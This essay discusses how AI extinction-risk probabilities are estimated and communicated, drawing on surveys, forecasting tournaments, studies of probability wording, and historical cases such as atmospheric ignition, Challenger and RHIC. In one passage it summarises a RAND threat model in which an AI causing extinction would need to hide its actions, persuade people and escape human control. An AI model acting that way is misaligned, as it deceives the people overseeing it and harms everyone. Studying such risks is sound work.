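Narayanan and Kapoor object to using this particular kind of estimate to justify public policy. They have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Katja Grace replies that investors and doctors already act on subjective probabilities of unrepeatable events. Her reply works well against anyone who thinks that only frequencies count, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view.

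The analogy is weaker against that narrower objection, because investors and doctors get a kind of feedback that people who forecast extinction never get. Investors who keep misjudging companies lose money and, with it, their influence on prices. A doctor's patients are all different, but enough of them recover or die for the doctor to learn which signs matter.

Betting can't easily test these percentages either. A bet on extinction can't pay the winner afterwards, so the pessimist has to take the money now and return it with interest if humanity survives. For a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the fair interest is about 11 percent in total, or roughly one percentage point a year. For a 5 percent chance by 2100, it is about 0.07 of a point a year. Inflation and doubts about repayment could easily shift interest rates by more than either figure, so even a large market in such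 loans would reveal little about the risk.

Investors also mostly risk their own money, whereas a government that restricts a technology places the burden on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor use this difference to argue against restrictions, but companies that develop a dangerous technology also put other people at risk.

### Reference classes

Some forecasters think a rough reference class is better than none. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several such classes for the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. The table gives the results for extinction over fifty years, with the weighted averages multiplied by today's population.

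| Reference class | Range | Average | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 555 million |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 327 million |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 450,000 |

The average for newly capable species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats, so people who compare AI with the arrival of humans among the large animals will be more frightened than people who compare it with asteroids. Arguments between them can turn into what critics call reference-class tennis, in which each side keeps repeating its favourite comparison.

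The figure for earlier inventions depends on a mathematical convention. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid forecasting zero, Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 6.25 percent for seven inventions and 0.6 percent for 81. The percentage therefore depends mainly on how many past inventions someone chose to count as threatening.

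Freitas-Groff acknowledges these judgement calls and combines the classes into a range from one in 10,000 to one in six for extinction by 2070. In response to the complaint about tennis, he says that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and is probably the main use of the exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no such class is relevant to the two questions that matter most, whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

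### Smaller harms and nearer dates

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, tested forecasts by tying each one to a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and which might reveal something about larger ones.

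Tetlock is involved in a project of this kind, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. Four leading AI models search the web and forecast a long list of harms, and the institute publishes the median of their answers. The harms range from incidents that cause deaths or damage above a set threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe was 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The institute's human experts had given 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

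The models' forecasts of smaller harms can be tested against outcomes within a few years. The twelve-month figure for catastrophe can't be tested that quickly, since rejecting a yearly chance of 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe. How much we can infer about forecasts of large harms from the record on small ones depends on whether the harms have the same causes. Large and small asteroid impacts do, because they follow the same physics. But a model might predict losses from AI-assisted fraud very well and still be unable to predict whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

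According to the institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on its general forecasting test in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to more unusual questions. About a year earlier, the AI models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions in the institute's tests. The Outlook also includes conditional forecasts. For example, the models' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high if AI progresses faster than they forecast.

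Another substitute is to score the same people on questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its 2022 tournament in a September 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. According to Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, superforecasters answering questions about AI progress had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that later occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6 percent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

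This matters for the reliability debate because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts, if one has to trust anyone. The superforecasters were also much less worried about extinction, and their expectation of slower progress can't easily explain the whole gap. Multiplying their 0.38 percent by the ratio of the two averages, about 2.5, gives roughly 1 percent, a third of the experts' 3 percent. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the groups also disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed. Forecasting questions about the pace of progress can't settle that disagreement. A difference between the groups also doesn't show that the more worried individuals within each group were the better forecasters.

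In the same tournament, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method that had worked about as well as ordinary scoring when people forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may just have known their fellow participants well. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so a person's general outlook probably influences their estimate for AI as much as anything they know about it.

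Near-term questions would be more useful if they bore directly on the danger. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would be informative about AI risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. The answers could show whether people change their minds when events contradict their expectations, though they won't establish whether anyone's p(doom) is correct.

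Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubted that probability forecasts were much use to policymakers and examined concrete scenarios instead. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how his team tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat. In their analysis, nuclear war would not kill everyone. Engineered pathogens might, if something also reached the communities that isolated themselves, and so might a few hundred megatons of exceptionally powerful greenhouse gases. The team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need an objective that involved it, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the means to keep going without humans. Researchers can at least look for signs of these capabilities in actual systems. But a list of requirements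 doesn't yield a probability, and the team may have overlooked a scenario.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg deal with that last possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted by safety arguments about particle accelerators. They point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

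$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a team of physicists calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in their argument, and that with a flawed argument the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,300. Almost all of that total comes from the case in which the physicists made a mistake, so checking the argument for errors would help far more than making the calculation more precise.

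The same reasoning limits how confident a sceptic about AI can be. Someone who is 90 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and would put the chance at 5 percent if the argument were wrong, has to accept an overall chance of 0.5 percent. To reach one in a million, they would need to be 99.998 percent sure of the argument.

The formula can also lower an estimate. If a detailed argument implies a 5 percent risk, and someone gives it an even chance of being sound and would otherwise say 0.1 percent, the result is 2.55 percent. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what the person would believe without it. For one-in-a-billion claims, doubt nearly always raises the estimate, because hardly anyone would otherwise give a figure that low.

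Someone still has to estimate the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the possibility of error often dominates the assessment of unlikely disasters. They agree, but correctly add that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess. The formula is still useful because it shows which guess the answer depends on, and it often shows that anyone who states a very small probability is claiming to be nearly infallible.

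### Intervals and the expected loss

If nobody can defend a single figure, it may be more honest to give a range. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at about 0.1 percent. If both numbers are treated as chances that everyone dies, the expected loss ranges from 8.3 million to 1.66 billion deaths.

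A single expected loss requires a view on how likely the different parts of the interval are:

| Treatment of the interval from 0.1 to 20 percent | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Use the geometric midpoint | 1.4% | 117 million |
| Treat every doubling as equally likely, then take the mean | 3.8% | 312 million |
| Treat every percentage point as equally likely, then take the mean | 10.05% | 834 million |

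The endpoints are the same in every row, but the largest total is about seven times the smallest. The high end of the interval accounts for most of the expected deaths in both means. Someone who gives the worried group a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the sceptics a nine-in-ten chance, still arrives at about 2.1 percent, or 173 million expected deaths, nearly all of which come from the worried group's estimate.

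Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that the mean is misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 percent. The mean is indeed a poor guide to the most plausible value, but expected deaths still depend on it. In the table's middle row, the risk has an even chance of being below 1.4 percent, although the mean is 3.8 percent.

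Someone who won't say how likely the different parts of the interval are can't calculate an expected loss. Even if they accept that equal expected losses are equally bad, they also can't say whether the danger is as bad as the certain death of 415 million people, because their interval includes chances above and below 5 percent.

They may still be able to make decisions. In a comment on a newsletter post by Gary Marcus, a researcher who models AI risk recommends starting with the probability at which a particular decision would change. Suppose a measure would remove the whole risk but do harm equivalent to a million deaths. On expected deaths alone, it is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above 0.012 percent, so people at both ends of the interval should support it. If the harm were equivalent to 100 million deaths, the threshold would be 1.2 percent, and the two groups would disagree.

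## Experiments on asking for and stating small probabilities

People's answers to a question about extinction seem to depend very heavily on whether it uses percentages or odds, even though a 0.012 percent chance is the same as a chance of about 1 in 8,300. The Forecasting Research Institute was surprised to find this when it surveyed members of the public to compare them with the specialists in its 2022 tournament.

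### Asking for percentages or for odds

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger recalls wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

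The institute then gave the same group a different questionnaire. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Expected deaths | Median odds | Expected deaths |
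|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 415 million | 1 in 15 million | 553 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 166 million | 1 in 30 million | 277 |

The percentages were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high as the odds. The percentage that the graduates first gave implied more expected deaths from any cause than there are people in the United States, while the odds they gave later implied about as many as in the crash of a single very large airliner.

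Karger's explanation is that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. But the second set of answers isn't necessarily more accurate, because the institute changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, and either could have lowered the estimates. People who discussed the result online suggested ways to separate the two effects, such as keeping the odds but listing only common events, like a die landing on five, or listing the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 percent.

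The 1 in 15 million figure probably came partly from the list of examples. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a later survey, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger says these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only want to convey that the risk is very low.

The graduates had also named the year in which they expected humanity to die out, and their median answer was 2500. If the yearly risk were constant and humanity had an even chance of surviving until then, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11 percent, which is far closer to 5 percent than to 1 in 15 million. People like round years as much as round percentages, so the date doesn't confirm the 5 percent, but it makes it hard to believe that the graduates had thought extinction almost impossible all along.

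When members of the public say 5 percent, then, they mostly mean "unlikely, but I can imagine it". Some prominent people seem to use percentages the same way. Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15 percent, which is higher than the median answer to any of AI Impacts' extinction questions.

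When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the second questionnaire on experts, so it is unknown whether the same applies to them. One of its employees guessed that the effect would be smaller, since most of the experts had thought about the subject beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still matter. If a change of format cut the AI experts' 3 percent by a factor of only 100, the expected number of deaths implied by their forecast would fall from about 250 million to 2.5 million.

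An hour of argument has a surprisingly small effect compared with this. Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate at the Harvard talk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3. People who raised their estimates more also tended to gain more confidence in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really changed their minds. But the questionnaire offered only ranges, so nobody could write 1 in 15 million.

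Karger wants to find out which format works best by asking people about rare events with known probabilities, such as deaths from bee stings or falling fridges. His collaborator Pavel Atanasov is leading such an experiment, and the first few hundred participants answered more accurately in some formats than in others. A format that works for bee stings might still fail for extinction, but it would have some evidence to support it, unlike the percentages used now.

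### Words for small chances

A forecaster who distrusts numbers can use a phrase such as "very unlikely" instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very unlikely" as a chance of less than 10 percent and "virtually certain" as more than 99 percent. Readers who haven't seen these definitions have to guess which probabilities the phrases stand for.

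The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how well people understand the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for probabilities. In their largest study, of about 10,000 people in 24 countries, only 27 percent read the phrases as the panel intends, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most people gave numbers too close to 50 percent, so they overestimated the chances that the panel called low and underestimated those it called high. When the researchers printed the numerical ranges beside the words, the share who read them correctly rose to 40 percent.

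When the chance of extinction is small, this error always makes it seem larger. Suppose a panel of experts called extinction "very unlikely" and meant 5 percent. A reader who took that to mean 20 percent would think the expected loss was 1.66 billion people instead of 415 million.

Readers also misunderstand in different ways. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu's group found that people's interpretations varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. *Lost in translation?* compares how British and Chinese readers interpret the IPCC's terms. The British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official ranges, while the Chinese readers' differed much more and also varied more from person to person.

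The position of the numbers matters too. Researchers tested several ways of showing readers the official key that American intelligence agencies use to match probability words to numerical ranges. Without the key, 32 percent of people's readings agreed with the official meaning. Putting the range in brackets in the sentence raised agreement to 66 percent, but making readers click on a link or hover over the word to see it helped little. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people words, numbers or both. Numbers, alone or with words, worked better than words alone and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones.

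The intelligence agencies' definitions also conflict with the IPCC's. The agencies define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent, while the IPCC defines it as less than 10 percent. If the phrase describes the chance of human extinction, the agencies' range implies 415 million to 1.66 billion expected deaths, and the IPCC's implies fewer than 830 million. Two people could each use the phrase correctly under their own definition and still differ by more than a billion expected deaths.

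Verma, Howgego and Padma report that IPCC authors reacted differently to Budescu's results. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of the latest report and none had seriously objected to the wording. This is a weak defence, because someone who has misunderstood "unlikely" doesn't know it and so has no reason to object.

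Elke Weber and Denis Hilton in 1990, and Adam Harris and Adam Corner in 2011, reported that people also read the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse. For example, a "slight chance" of a stroke as a side effect sounds larger than a "slight chance" of a rash. One possible reason is that overlooking a serious danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, so people feel safer reading the word as a warning. This effect is easy to miss because the worst events also tend to be rare, and readers who know that an event is rare lower the number again.

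When a speaker calls extinction "unlikely", many listeners will probably think of a higher probability than the speaker intended, both because they pull low probabilities towards 50 percent and because extinction is so severe. Some listeners will instead take the word to mean that they can stop thinking about the risk.

That second reaction fits an experiment by Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A speaker could call a 5 percent chance "unlikely" or "a real possibility", but the first suggests that no action is needed and the second suggests that it is. An expert who only wants to say how likely extinction is should therefore use a number. One who also wants to say that it is worth worrying about can do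 so separately, so that people can disagree with the advice without disputing the estimate.

People who still prefer words usually worry that a number sounds more exact than the knowledge behind it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) examined this worry using data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a concern, but that replacing numbers with phrases, or with too few categories, made the forecasts less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, who also worked on the study, added that precision was especially valuable for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

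Chances of 1 percent and 9 percent are both "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the second implies nine times as many expected deaths. However, the tournament's forecasters could learn from their results, and Mellers and Friedman could use the outcomes to confirm that the fine distinctions reflected real differences in probability. Neither is possible with extinction, so the finding supports saying "about 5 percent" instead of "very unlikely", but gives little support for saying "5.3 percent".

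### Percentages, frequencies and familiar risks

The format of a probability also affects how risky it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5 percent" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "5 in 100". The paper advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, and recommends giving the same risk in more than one format. For example, a communicator might say that a treatment has a 5 percent success rate and works for five out of every 100 people.

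This advice is sensible in medicine, where there really are 100 patients, but misleading for extinction. Someone who translates "a 5 percent chance that everyone dies" into "five out of every 100 people will die" has replaced the gamble with the certain loss, and whether the two are equally bad is the question in dispute. A translation that keeps the gamble would describe 100 worlds like ours, where everybody dies in five and nobody dies in the other 95. That is an odd thing to picture, but it is accurate and makes clear that either everyone dies or no one does.

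It is also uncertain whether frequencies are easier to understand. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes research on weather forecasts in which Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood the plain probability better than the frequency. In another experiment it covers, people had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when they knew the probability that the wind would be *above* 20 knots, but far more when they knew the probability that it would be *below* 20, although subtracting either number from 100 percent gives the other. Forecasters should therefore state the probability of the event that calls for action. For example, they should tell a government deciding whether to restrict AI that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction, rather than a 95 percent chance of survival, even though both are the same forecast.

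At much lower probabilities, people have a different difficulty, because the numbers mean little to them without context. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and compared the danger with others, such as death in a car accident, to see whether ordinary people could tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge the difference between low probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

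Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with evaluability, the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea that some quantities are hard to judge on their own. Most people who learn that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident don't know whether that is good or bad for a plant, so the number hardly affects how safe they feel. The researchers found that it helps to give people a set of comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, which let them draw on their feelings about risks they know.

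David Ritchie, who worked at the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, proposed in *The Improbability Scale* (2005) that all improbable events be put on one scale. His reason was that scientists otherwise describe them in a mixture of negative exponents and "parts in a thousand" that the public can't easily compare.

For extinction, a list of comparisons might look like this:

| Chance | Familiar event with that chance | Expected deaths if everyone is at risk |
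|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | A die lands on five | 1.4 billion |
| 1 in 20 | Drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty | 415 million |
| 1 in 100 | An American dies in a car accident, over a lifetime | 83 million |
| 1 in 1,024 | A coin lands heads ten times in a row | 8.1 million |
| 1 in 300,000 | Lightning kills a given person, over a lifetime | 28,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | A random newborn becomes US president | 830 |

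In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the worried group's estimate of 20 percent is slightly above the top row, and the sceptical group's 0.1 percent is almost exactly the chance of ten heads in a row. Seen this way, the sceptics don't look complacent, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone is still large compared with the risk from lightning.

Comparisons can also mislead if the risks cover different periods. The Effective Altruism Forum post that put the risk from AI at 1 or 2 percent said readers were a lot more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 percent. If the AI estimate also covers a lifetime, the risk from AI is either about the same or about twice as large. The post's claim is true only if all or most of the AI risk falls within the next decade or two.

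In both the chemical-plant experiments and the survey of college graduates, researchers gave people familiar risks for comparison. The comparisons in the chemical-plant experiments helped people understand a probability that someone had already worked out. The graduates had to estimate the probability themselves, and they may have taken their answers from the examples. The list above is therefore fairly safe to use when explaining somebody's 5 percent, since it can't change that person's estimate. Anyone who used it to ask for an estimate would need to try several different lists and see how much the answers changed.

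### Stated uncertainty and trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments published in 2020, one of them run on the BBC News website. People noticed when uncertainty was added to a published figure, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

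Their figures concerned subjects such as immigration and global warming, where the range is usually narrow compared with the estimate. A reader who learns that AI researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent might well trust the 5 percent less, which would be reasonable because that number deserves less trust than an immigration figure.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* reports more encouraging results from experiments on weather forecasts, in which calibrated probabilities led to better decisions and made people trust the forecast more. But nobody can say that a forecast of extinction is calibrated.

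Forecasters may also worry about their reputations. Collins and Mandel found that when an event forecast as unlikely happened, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of words. Words did better when the event did not happen, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Someone who gives a smaller AI disaster a 5 percent chance is therefore partly protected if it occurs. If it doesn't, as the forecaster expects, someone who called it "unlikely" will look slightly better, although the outcome doesn't show that either of them knew more.

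### Rewriting a headline about the 2023 survey

AI Impacts' question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but headlines in January 2024 reported the answer as a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. They also presented the median answer from a very divided group as the finding of a profession.

Another mistake is to read the median of 5 percent as the share of researchers who are worried. This greatly understates how widespread the concern is, because almost 58 percent of the researchers gave a probability of 5 percent or more on the question about extremely bad outcomes.

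A sentence that avoids both errors has to give the event, the period, the spread of answers and the source:

In an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

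The word "ever" is there because the question had no deadline. A shorter version for a newspaper headline could be "Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 5 percent chance that AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it". This leaves out the spread of answers and the date, which could go in the article's first paragraph. It keeps "or permanently disempowers it", which is the most important phrase to keep if readers are going to convert the 5 percent into a number of deaths.

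## Historical cases: how experts judged and announced small chances of disaster

The researchers in the 2023 survey typed in their own percentages, so anyone can check a headline against their answers. For some older figures on the chance of global disaster, it is hard to tell whether an expert ever gave them. One dates from the project to build the first atomic bomb, when physicists wondered whether the explosion might kill everyone.

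### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, and if that energy set off more fusions, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry. In a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled doing the calculation and finding such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

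The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote this argument up in 1946. Where they lacked data, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and they still found that the losses were always larger. They gave no numerical probability, but the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning and thought further work highly desirable.

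The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in a magazine in 1959. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, published by Inside Science, reproduces her account. She wrote that Compton told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time of the project, a chance of three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck also wrote that Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with a limit above zero.

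In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as if it were a real probability. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never seems to have corrected Buck and had every reason to. This is plausible, although Compton died only three years after Buck's article appeared. If Kent is right, the estimate was worthless, but Compton, one of the project's leaders, sincerely thought a three-in-a-million risk to everyone was about as much as the war could justify.

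Bethe's own language had also become firmer. Shortly after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". He later called it impossible, and he may have meant the same thing both times. But a senator had no way of knowing that, and could reasonably have imagined a chance of one in a thousand.

The story has kept changing. Horgan's note on the interview and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both give Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's. In a version published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, its former director Jason Matheny says that Enrico Fermi, by one account, put the chance as high as 10 percent, and that nobody did the calculations until after the test. Bethe remembered Fermi taking bets on the end of the world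 as a joke to relieve the tension. People probably believe that nobody checked beforehand because the report is dated 1946.

PC Gamer's article describes a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students. They want AI developers to calculate the chance that an advanced system escapes human control, as Compton supposedly did for the bomb. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because no known calculation gave Compton a probability. The physicists addressed the worry by showing that the reaction could not sustain itself. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as the oceans contain. Nobody can yet make similar calculations for superintelligence.

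### The space shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At the managers' rate, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

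Some data supported the higher figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and perhaps 1 in 100 for one built with special care. NASA officials answered that a rocket carrying people gets so much care that its chance of success is necessarily close to 100 percent. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the shuttle was that reliable or that it needed to be.

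He found the same confusion in how managers treated warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint, and managers could not use it to calculate how much margin was left.

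Neither number seems to have played any part in the discussions on the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the O-rings. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. An average over all flights would not have helped much, because they had to judge the danger of this particular flight. In 1989, three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, analysed the records of the earlier flights. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13 percent near freezing point, and would have been about 2 percent if NASA had waited for a day at 60 degrees Fahrenheit (about 16 degrees Celsius).

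The public had not heard risk estimates anywhere near 1 in 100. NASA was flying a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger, and Feynman complained that the agency had encouraged ordinary citizens to board a dangerous machine as if it were as safe as an airliner.

The shuttle's flight record can settle this dispute. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The probability of losing at least two was about 39 percent if the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. The engineers' figure may not have been exactly right, and the risk certainly changed over thirty years, but the managers' figure was far too low.

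### Particle accelerators

In 1999 some members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together. If several unlikely assumptions about physics all held, the collisions could produce a "killer strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts every nucleus it touches into more of itself.

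Two groups of physicists looked for evidence that this had not happened in nature. Wit Busza and his colleagues, whom Brookhaven had asked to review the danger, relied on the fact that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of being struck by heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. Arnon Dar and his colleagues at the European laboratory CERN used the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets should destroy stars as well. Both groups derived upper bounds, meaning the highest chance of disaster they considered compatible with the observations. Kent multiplied such bounds by the world population at the time, about six billion.

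| Bound for ten years of running RHIC | Highest chance of disaster | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza's group, less cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Dar's group, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza's group gave weaker bounds, including one of 1 in 10,000, which they wrote still left "a comfortable margin of error". That bound allows up to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised the phrase, they removed it, tightened the calculation by a factor of ten and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

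Kent later guessed how good physicists had come to write such a thing. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be a miracle. That sounds enormously reassuring. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the chance that there were none at all is

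$$e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

Dar's group made a related slip when they wrote that their main bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. If each run carried a 1 in 50 million risk of disaster, the expected number of disasters would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

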